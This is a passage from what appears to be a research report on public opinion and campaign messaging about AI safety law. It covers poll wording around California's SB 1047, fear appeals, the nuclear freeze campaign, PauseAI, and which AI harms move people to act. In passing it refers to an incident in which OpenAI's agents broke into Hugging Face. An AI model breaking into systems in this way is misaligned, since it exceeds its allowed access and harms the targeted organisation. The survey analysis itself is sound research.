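Other answers are the "pseudo-opinions" that Rethink Priorities warned about, which people form on the spot. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Such answers aren't always random, because someone who has never heard of a particular AI bill may judge it by a settled belief that companies should not police themselves. A pollster can then learn about the person's attitude to companies from the answer, but almost nothing about the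 bill.

Letting people easily say they don't know reveals some of this uncertainty. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 36% of respondents would support a data centre in their community, 32% would oppose one and 32% were unsure. The researchers linked the split to how little people knew about data centres. Opinions like these can change quickly once a local campaign begins.

A sponsor with a cause can take advantage of both habits. AIPI says part of its mission is to "pressure lawmakers to take action", but it has published its full questions, so its wording is easy to check. It also reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results matched closely. This is good evidence that AIPI's online panels are sound, but not that its questions were fair, because YouGov used the same ones.

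### California's rival polls

The clearest example of a poll sponsor's influence comes from California in 2024, when legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Both sides published polls to sway the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill.

In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2024) found 59% of Californians in favour of SB1047. A month later the firm Bold Decision found only 28% in favour, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the wording. In September AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 62% support.

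| Poll | How the question described SB 1047 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests, and liability for developers who cause catastrophic harm without taking precautions; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, large fines for small startups, and companies leaving California; no argument in favour | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

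Each pollster surveyed about 1,000 Californians online, so sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 30 points. Bold Decision's respondents had also just read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that the bill would require small startups to "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats".

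The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which few small startups could afford. The Chamber replied that the question drew on the bill's own language about penalties. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

Supporters of the bill also produced figures that suited them. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) came from Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's official backers. AIPI's July question was much more balanced than the Chamber's, but it still made the bill sound easy to accept, since few people would object to making a company liable for a catastrophe that it took no proper precautions to prevent.

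Wording also affected views on who should act. Bold Decision asked whether AI policy was best addressed at the federal or the state level, and voters chose federal by 51% to 25%. AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47% wanted the state to take the lead, against 34% who wanted only federal rules.

The poll with Ball is the most useful of these because it kept adding objections. After the first question, AIPI gave voters a fuller set of arguments, including the claim that the bill would concentrate power in a few companies. Supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 (54% to 28%). AIPI then listed prominent people and groups on each side, and the lead fell to 15 points (48% to 33%). Supporters still outnumbered opponents, even though a critic of the bill had helped write the wording.

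### When people hear both sides

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, a 2007 paper by political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, reports an influential set of experiments on how opposing arguments combine. In one, they asked people about a proposal to limit urban growth. Some participants read that it would preserve open space, some read that it would raise housing costs, and others read both arguments or neither.

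A single strong argument moved people's opinions toward the side it supported. When people read strong arguments on both sides, their views resembled those of people who had read neither. A strong argument also influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one more often.

When opposing arguments cancel out, people return to the opinion they would have held anyway, which doesn't necessarily leave the public evenly divided. On AI, that opinion seems to favour safety rules, which may be why SB 1047 kept a lead after voters had read objections to it. But people with no earlier view of a technical bill have little to return to, so the side with the stronger argument could win.

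Chong and Druckman's participants also read the arguments in an experiment that presented both sides. In a real campaign, one side may have far more money, and many voters will hear only that side's arguments.

### From a principle to a measure

People often endorse a principle more readily than the means of carrying it out. Researchers first documented this gap on issues other than AI. By the 1990s, nearly all white Americans told pollsters that black and white children should go to the same schools, but far fewer wanted the federal government to ensure this. Some opposed federal involvement because their commitment to the principle was weak, while others distrusted the federal government or objected to methods such as busing.

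A survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organisation RAND suggests a similar gap on AI. In spring 2025, 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above", ahead of the US government, private firms and various partnerships.

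Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion, but it could equally come from people who firmly believe that nobody on the list deserves their trust. The question also asked about running AI systems rather than regulating them. Even so, a bill has to put someone in charge, and some people who support oversight will dislike whichever body it names. Respondents who worried most about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government or private firms, while those who cared most about monitoring leaned towards multinational partnerships.

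A policy can get much less support in a referendum than in polls, as American votes on gun control show. In 2016, national polls put support for background checks on all gun sales at between about 80% and 90%. That November, Maine and Nevada held referendums on extending the checks to most private sales. Maine's measure failed with 48% in favour, and Nevada's passed with just over 50%, a margin of about 10,000 votes.

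Both states have many gun owners, but that only partly explains the result, since polls in each state had shown the measure comfortably ahead. Supporters also outspent opponents in both. But opponents could attack the details. In Maine they warned that someone who lent a rifle to a friend might break the law, a problem that doesn't come up when a pollster asks about "background checks". Unsure voters also tend to vote no in a referendum, whereas in a survey they can agree with an idea at no risk.

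Maine and Nevada are among the worst cases for supporters. Washington State had approved a similar measure in 2014 with 59% of the vote, a clear win but far below the support found in polls.

Polls on the FRONTIER Act or the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could overstate the eventual vote by less than the gun polls did, or by more, so it would be wrong to subtract 30 or 40 points from every AI poll. The gap could be smaller because gun owners are numerous, well organized and protective of something they already have, while frontier AI developers employ very few voters. It could be larger because most people know much more about guns than about AI models, so their opinions on AI may be easier to change. A background check is also easier to explain than an audit of a safety plan.

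### Majorities across many wordings

The best reply to these doubts is that many polls, with many wordings and sponsors, have found majorities for AI safety rules. AIPI asked eight questions about federal oversight and found support between 59% and 78%, with the pro-oversight answer ahead by at least five to two each time. Gallup ran its survey with a partner devoted to American competitiveness, and Quinnipiac, which reported similarly high figures, has no AI policy to promote.

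The results also hold outside online panels. In May 2026 Fox News surveyed 1,002 registered voters, most of them in live telephone interviews, and found that they ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. Public Citizen (2026) compiled a list of polls in April, including one from a year earlier in which 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and had little reason to list unfavourable polls, but it did not conduct the poll that found 64% support.

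This is strong evidence that most Americans want binding safety rules of some kind, because several pollsters found that support using questions they wrote themselves. It is much weaker evidence of support for a particular bill, because most of the questions described a goal or a general duty. Even AIPI's survey found majority support for a ban on more powerful AI only when the alternative was no regulation at all.

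Opponents of SB 1047 needed a misleading description of the bill to get more opposition than support in a poll. This should only partly reassure people who want safety laws, because an industry could use the same description in television advertisements.

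## Do concrete proposals engage people better than vague calls for action?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that answers this question for AI. To answer it, researchers would have to describe the same danger to all participants and randomly vary how specific the policy demand is. Neither the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg nor the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues did this.

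A campaign group could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. It could email its supporters the same paragraph about AI escaping human control, followed by one of three randomly assigned requests: to tell Congress to "act on AI", to require safety tests, or to pass a bill with a named tester, a deadline and a fine. It would then count how many people in each group wrote to their representative. If 4% wrote after one version and 6% after another, the group would need about 1,900 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

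Until someone does this, we have to rely on focus groups, experiments on other topics and the history of earlier campaigns. These suggest that people are more likely to act when a message tells them exactly what to do and convinces them that it will work. There is much less evidence that adding detail to the policy itself increases support, and some evidence that it reduces support.

### The Engagious message tests

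In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups on AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they felt about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a sponsor or report the number of participants or their scores, so the results are best read as informed impressions.

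The script moved from current problems, such as lost jobs, to future catastrophes and then to six policies:

- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks
- AI companies report worrying incidents
- companies have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- the government tightens export controls on AI chips
- states may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- citizens get more say over data centres.

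In the first round, participants supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from future AI. If that holds more widely, a campaigner can ask for a testing law without first persuading people that AI might kill everyone.

The first script did not make catastrophe seem plausible to conservatives. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", but the firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledged in the script that the risks sounded like science fiction. The story also made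 the danger, rather than the policies, more concrete.

Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" as a concept, because they mistrusted bureaucracy and accepted government regulation only grudgingly. Liberals liked the specific measures too, though one woman asked "Who's regulating the regulators?" and some expected companies to flout the measures or the government to enforce them badly.

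This is encouraging for people who write detailed proposals, but the phrase "more regulation" is unattractive as well as vague. Conservatives might have liked "Keep AI under human control", which is just as vague, better than any of the six policies. Engagious also didn't give some groups the vague demand and others the specific one.

The firm also tested an opposing script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and economic growth. But a real opponent would probably attack the policies, as opponents of SB 1047 did in California. Some of the conservative men raised this kind of objection, saying that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

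### Telling people exactly what to do

The classic experiment on specific instructions was about tetanus shots. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave students at Yale material on the disease, some of it frightening. Some students also got a plan for getting vaccinated, with a campus map showing the health centre and a request to find a free time in their week. Others got only a general recommendation. The researchers then checked who had gone for a shot. Yarnold (2016) gives the counts in *CTA vs. Not Chi-Square*.

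| | Specific plan | No specific plan |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening message | 8 of 29 (28%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| No frightening message | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |

Fear made students more favourable to vaccination and more likely to say they would get a shot. But among the frightened students, those with a plan were about eight times as likely to get the shot as those without one. Raising the level of fear did not change how likely students were to get it, but none of the students who had a plan and no fear did. Leventhal and colleagues concluded that people needed some fear before a plan could help.

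Yarnold goes further and gives fear the dominant role, since nobody acted without it. Nine vaccinations are weak evidence for that. If the true rate among students with only a plan had been almost 10%, a group of 30 could still have produced none by chance. The gap between 8 and 1 is more reliable, because chance alone would produce one that large only about 1% of the time.

A much larger test suggests that the effect of a map is real but usually small. In *Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions* (Baskin, 2018), a large American university emailed 30,748 students and employees about free flu shots, and half of the emails ended with a campus map marking the clinics. Of the people sent the map, 34% got a flu shot, compared with 32% of the others. The map added no new information, since everyone could click a link to a fuller list of clinics.

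Some of the emails also asked readers to consider how sick they might feel with flu, or how much work they might miss. Neither sentence had a detectable effect, nor did a raffle for gift cards. One mild sentence is not very frightening, so Baskin did not really test whether fear works. But it is more realistic to hope for two percentage points from a campaign email than for the 24 points in the tetanus study.

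Both experiments made the action more concrete without changing its purpose. The equivalent in an AI campaign is a message that gives the senator's name, the phone number, the date of the vote and a sentence to read out. A caller can use these details equally well to support a two-line demand or a 60-page bill.

### Fear, and whether the action works

Later researchers separated two kinds of reassurance that a frightening message can include: that the recommended action works, and that the listener is able to take it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. Each compared a frightening message with a milder one or none, and measured what people did or intended to do.

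Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations when they said the action worked and 0.18 when they did not. The average person who saw the message scored higher than about 64% of the comparison group in the first case and about 57% in the second. Telling people they were able to act made no detectable difference (0.29 with this reassurance and 0.31 without it). However, only one of the 84 papers tested that reassurance separately from the claim that the action worked, so it may help in ways the others could not detect.

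Health campaigns made up 80% of the sample behind these averages. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, but one phone call to a senator achieves almost nothing unless thousands of other people call too. The closest match to politics in the data is a group of 11 comparisons on environmental topics, where the average effect was only 0.06. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) reports that psychologists also disagree about whether solutions make dire climate warnings more convincing.

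The advice to show that an action works still fits what some AI campaigners have noticed. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told the news site Transformer that the task was to persuade people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes widespread frustration with AI companies and few ways to act on it. A specific bill can help, because a campaigner can explain how ten more votes in committee would move it forward much more easily than how a phone call would make AI safe in general.

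### When people dislike the remedy

A specific remedy can also make people doubt the problem. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argue that people often deny a problem because they dislike the solutions usually attached to it. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then considered a solution based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others a free-market one, such as new green technology.

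Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans accepted the temperature estimate when the proposed solution was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The proposed solution made no difference to Democrats. Liberals similarly played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

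The samples were small, between 120 and 188 people. Even if half of the largest sample were Republicans, each group would have had only 47, and the 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 points. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The effect is probably real in some form, since people reason this way in ordinary arguments, but it may be much smaller than the famous figures.

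If it applies to AI, people's reactions depend on which remedy a campaign names, not on how much detail it gives. A Republican who hears about the danger of rogue AI may start to doubt it if the proposed remedy is a new federal department, but may readily accept it if the remedy is requiring companies to fit an off switch. This would also explain why the conservatives in the Engagious groups preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

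### Why vague politicians get away with it

In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling used survey experiments to test whether voters punish vagueness. Some candidates took an exact position on a policy scale, and others gave only a range. On average, vagueness did not reduce support for a candidate, and it sometimes increased it.

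Vague candidates did especially well when voters knew the candidates' party. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but did not assume the worst about one from the other party. Without party labels, the voters who welcomed vagueness tended to be comfortable with risk or unsure of their own views.

Many people are unsure of their views on AI policy, so a legislator can probably say "I support AI safety" and lose almost no support. Some supporters will take that to mean a ban on superintelligence, others a rule about chatbots for children. A campaign can attract supporters with similarly vague language, but it will struggle to rally them when a specific measure comes to a vote, because some will realize they never wanted it.

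An election is an imperfect comparison. A candidate only has to win the vote, while an advocacy campaign also has to get people to phone, march and donate, and then get a government to take a specific action. Tomz and Van Houweling did not measure any of these.

### Four AI appeals

The table lists four public appeals about AI, from least to most specific. They show who signed the vague ones and who did not sign the detailed ones. The pause letter comes after the newer superintelligence statement because the letter specified who had to stop, what they had to stop and for how long.

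| Appeal | Demand | Supporters | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis | Open sceptics such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
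| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments step in | More than 30,000 people, including Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Hinton |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | A bill with definitions, a new regulator and prison terms | Sanders, Casar and some AI researchers | Marcus and the Alliance for Secure AI |

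The heads of the three companies signed only the extinction statement, a 22-word sentence that did not ask them to do anything. Altman complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Marcus, who had signed the letter, dropped out over the bill's permanent ban. Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden, both signed the superintelligence statement, but the bill's two lead sponsors are on the left.

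News coverage also differed. In May 2023 it focused on the fact that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone. After the pause letter, commentators argued about whether anyone could enforce a pause and whether China would ignore it. A group of European legislators working on the AI Act responded to the letter by calling for a world summit, but none of the leading labs paused. Much of the coverage of the superintelligence statement was about the strange mix of celebrities who signed it, and critics of the bill began with its definitions. A detailed demand gives journalists more to examine. That scrutiny is uncomfortable for campaigners, but it moves the debate from whether the danger exists to what the government should do about it.

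None of this proves that detail drove people away. The appeals also differed in severity, and an executive who opposes any ban might still endorse a detailed bill on incident reports. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement and sought signatures from prominent experts, while the Future of Life Institute ran the letter and the superintelligence statement and opened both to the public. The superintelligence statement came after two more years of news about AI, which may be why it drew more signatures than the letter. Nobody collects public signatures for bills in the same way, so a bill's short list of supporters does not mean it is unpopular.

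### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the best historical test of a demand that is specific but short. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Until then, peace groups had run separate campaigns against particular missiles and bombers. The freeze gave them one demand that a volunteer could explain on a doorstep. It was specific about what each government should do, but left negotiators to work out how to check compliance.

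The nuclear freeze proposal spread quickly. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it, and in June 1982 between 700,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York, one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That autumn, ten states voted on the proposal and nine passed it. About 60% of voters supported it overall, but only 52% did in California, after President Reagan campaigned against it.

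The campaign had much less success in Washington. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. By then members had added so many conditions that supporters and opponents disagreed about what it meant. The resolution was not binding, and three weeks later the House approved money for the new MX missile. The Senate set the freeze aside that October. In November the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, and a year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

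The simple demand for a freeze brought in millions of people and won referendums, but the American and Soviet governments never agreed to one. Some historians, notably Lawrence Wittner, credit the wider peace movement with pushing Reagan towards the talks that led to the 1987 treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev. It is also hard to know how much the simplicity of the demand mattered, because Americans were unusually frightened of nuclear war in the early 1980s and might have joined a movement with a different slogan.

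Around 70% of Americans favoured the nuclear freeze in polls, but most opposed it if it would leave the Soviet Union ahead. AI campaigners will recognise this problem. A short demand leaves out such complications, which lets opponents introduce them.

### One fixed demand or several changing ones

PauseAI has made a bet similar to Forsberg's. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They chose a pause secured by a binding treaty because it would gain time and is simple enough to organise around. Fournes leads PauseAI, and the essay is partly an appeal for funding.

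PauseAI describes the pause as a means to an end and says it would back a better option if one appeared. Its main aim is to build a group of voters who care about catastrophic risk and would support any serious safety law. To keep the movement from drifting, PauseAI requires its national chapters to follow a charter and can withdraw their right to use its name.

According to Transformer, a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 asked AI executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did the same, and drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The article suggests that demands with so many conditions can rally only a limited crowd. That may be true, but PauseAI's biggest protest, in London, drew only about 300. So far, neither PauseAI's demand nor the more careful one has attracted crowds close to the size of the freeze campaign's.

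AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that building one is a mistake because it would tend to get stuck on old demands. People who join a movement commit to its specific demands and judge its success by them, so a change of demand can feel like betrayal. But Leicht thinks the right AI policy keeps changing, because it depends on how developers train their models and how far behind China is. His example is a pause at the level of GPT-4, which the 2023 letter demanded and which would now mean withdrawing several generations of products.

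Leicht doesn't think vagueness solves the problem, because legislators can satisfy a movement that only wants "AI safety" with a popular law that does nothing about the main dangers. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could always count the deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht would prefer groups that speak for particular people on particular issues, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

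Leicht's objection is strongest against demands that include a technical number. "No training above 10²⁵ operations" will become outdated quickly as methods improve, whereas "no superintelligence until its makers can show that they control it" could last for decades. The second demand is also vaguer, so a movement that chooses it will have to trust somebody else to set the threshold. Leicht is less convincing on narrow groups, because a dozen of them could each get a small law passed without any of them working on the risk of losing control of AI.

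PauseAI's leaders may intend to switch to a better policy when one comes along, but they can't be sure that their members will follow. The nuclear freeze campaign faced this problem after 1984, when it turned to narrower goals such as a ban on nuclear tests. It merged with another peace group in 1987 and never again drew crowds like those of 1982, although by then Reagan and Gorbachev were negotiating and nuclear war had begun to seem less likely.

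## Which harms and frames move people to act?

Messages about human extinction ranked last in two studies that tested messages about many AI harms. Americans found messages about jobs and children the most compelling, and British adults were most ready to act after reading about environmental damage. However, groups with an interest in mobilizing the public ran both studies, and the rankings seem to rest mostly on what people said they felt or would do.

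### Jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their 18 messages on Americans in October 2025. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, and a third works for Blue State, an agency that runs political and charity campaigns. These three know how to write campaign messages, but the strategy they argue for is also one that organisations like theirs would carry out.

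Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while respondents more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and extinction. Extinction scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

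Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its average. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without its message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Better messages might also have raised the extinction theme's score. The test took place months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so no message could use that story.

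The jobs result has a different weakness. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even a very compelling message about jobs could therefore lead people to retrain instead of protesting.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between worry and politics. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, who were widely pessimistic about AI's effect on the labour market and showed substantial demand for government action. Yet AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. They also counted signatures on Change.org petitions, which measure action more directly than a ranking of messages does.

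### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction scored low. According to terror management theory, people push away thoughts of death and defend their existing beliefs when reminded of it. People also underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI self-improvement seems unrealistic to them. Finally, nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people engage less with information they can't relate to their own lives.

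The paper acknowledges that the evidence for applying these ideas to AI is thin. The Many Labs 4 project repeated a classic terror management experiment in many laboratories and reported in 2022 that it had failed to reproduce the effect. Across the fear studies that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled, frightening messages increased action on average, especially when they said the remedy worked. People may ignore extinction messages because the messages offer no believable remedy, rather than because they mention death.

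Poor intuition about exponential growth could explain why people doubt that AI will become dangerous within a few years. It explains less about how people respond when they are told only that AI could end humanity.

The argument about personal relevance comes largely from research on memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions, whereas factual information changed those views significantly. However, the experience was brief and much milder than losing a job to AI.

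People also worry about others more than this argument implies. Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025 (*Study Report*). 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% said the opposite.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare after the 2023 extinction statement, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. But search figures measure curiosity rather than willingness to act, and a news story about a named person gives people something specific to search for.

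The movement against nuclear weapons is a counterexample, since it drew huge crowds by warning of mass death. According to the paper, this worked because people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, a real AI disaster could make extinction much easier to talk about, even if the message stayed the same.

### The British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a randomized trial with 3,467 adults. The trial tested 11 arguments about AI, covering harms such as job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result. The blog post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports four of the scores on the trial's index of willingness to act.

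| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

In ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, Social Change Lab ranks the environment, jobs and extinction in the same order. Neither article explains how the index works. The top harm's score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the leader to 100 and scored the others in proportion. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on it. Scores of 100 and 14 could mean that the environmental argument raised willingness to act by 20 points and the extinction argument by 2.8, or that the increases were only 2 points and 0.28. The order of the harms is therefore more useful to a campaigner than the size of the gaps.

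More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a promise, but the total combines all participants, so we can't tell from it whether the environmental argument produced more signatures than the extinction argument. To tell whether reading about any harm made a difference, we would also need the signing rate among people who read nothing about AI's dangers.

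Comparing the signing rates for separate harms would be hard even with 3,467 people. If each person read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers. If a quarter of them signed, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

In the study, anger predicted action better than fear or anxiety did. According to the blog post, people were also readier to act on harms that are happening now and that affect others, especially those they feel responsible for. But the study didn't randomly assign people to feel angry, and those who get angry about AI may be the kind of people who sign petitions anyway. A message that makes calmer readers angry might therefore not make them sign.

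Social Change Lab has a stake in the environmental result. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent funder. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Social Change Lab also acknowledged in the proposal that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilise people outside it.

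### Why the environment came first

People concerned about AI's environmental damage can appeal to local officials with the power to act, an advantage that doesn't depend on the nature of the harm. Someone frightened of superintelligence has no such local office to write to. As the ZNetwork article points out, a data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and approval from officials who can refuse it. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents generated more than 96,000 emails to the city council.

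*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's London protest of about 300 people with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 signatures helped stop a data centre. The comparison exaggerates the difference in how strongly the two harms move people to act, because signing a petition is much easier than marching and the residents had a good chance of winning.

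An environmental campaign may work less well across party lines in the US. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier, and that Democrats drove much of the increase. Worries about the local effects of data centres were more widely shared. AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) lists electricity prices, power cuts and water supply among these worries, and reports public support for regulating data centre development. A campaign in a conservative town would probably do better to focus on electricity bills than on climate change.

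### The worst fear is not always the best message

The ranking of harms depends on the question asked. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report that Social Change Lab found that people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare. The network infers that warfare is the most likely to prompt protest, but the environment ranks first on the action index, which suggests otherwise.

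| Study | What people judged | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, US | Which message was most compelling | Jobs, then children |
| Social Change Lab, UK | Willingness to act | Environment |
| Social Change Lab, UK | Concern | AI-enabled warfare |
| Travis M., US | Concern | Misinformation, then scams and authoritarian control |

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study left out. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Travis M. tested an environmental theme, so the environment could not have come first in either study. According to the blog post, Social Change Lab's trial did not include children as a separate harm, and adding them would probably have raised the low score for relationships. Americans and Britons may also differ. Whatever the reason, a campaigner who picks a subject from a poll about worries could easily pick the wrong one.

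### Stories with a victim

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read a short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics.

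All of the stories increased concern about AI, but those with a victim increased it significantly more. Participants also rated the stories with a victim as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one that was invented rather than taken from news reports.

This complicates the advice to talk about harms close to home. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score for extinction to its theme, but a message about everyone dying usually also lacks a person to care about. A story about one technician who loses control of an AI system might do better than a warning about eight billion deaths, even though both are about the same danger. Ward's experiment measured only concern, so it can't show whether the more worried readers would have acted.

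### Arguments for and against AI risk

Stories work partly because readers don't stop to argue with them. AI Impacts tested explicit arguments that AI is dangerous in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, then showed them one of 11 arguments and asked again.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If the material had no overall effect, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts then ran a round with 500 people and no counterarguments. In that round, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

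The counterarguments probably caused much of the reversal, though AI Impacts changed them between rounds instead of randomly assigning them. Each one also appeared without a reply. In Chong and Druckman's experiments on urban growth, strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled each other out, so replies might have offset the counterarguments here.

The people in AI Impacts' polls were poor judges of which arguments were persuasive. One of the 11 arguments only predicted that AI would contribute to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round, so the exact ranks mean little. But the result is a reason to be cautious about MaxDiff tests, which also rely on what people find compelling.

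The argument from expert opinion did worst. It gave 5% as an example of the chance of extinction that experts accept, but participants' average estimate beforehand was 24%, so the argument may have reassured some of them.

Arguments about people misusing AI, or ordinary human processes getting out of hand, did better than arguments about hostile new machines. Other results fit this pattern. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. In the message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, and Ward's most compelling story was the one about a nerve agent. A campaign about catastrophe may therefore find it easier to begin with terrorists than with rogue AI, although a law against misuse would not necessarily address loss of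 control.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

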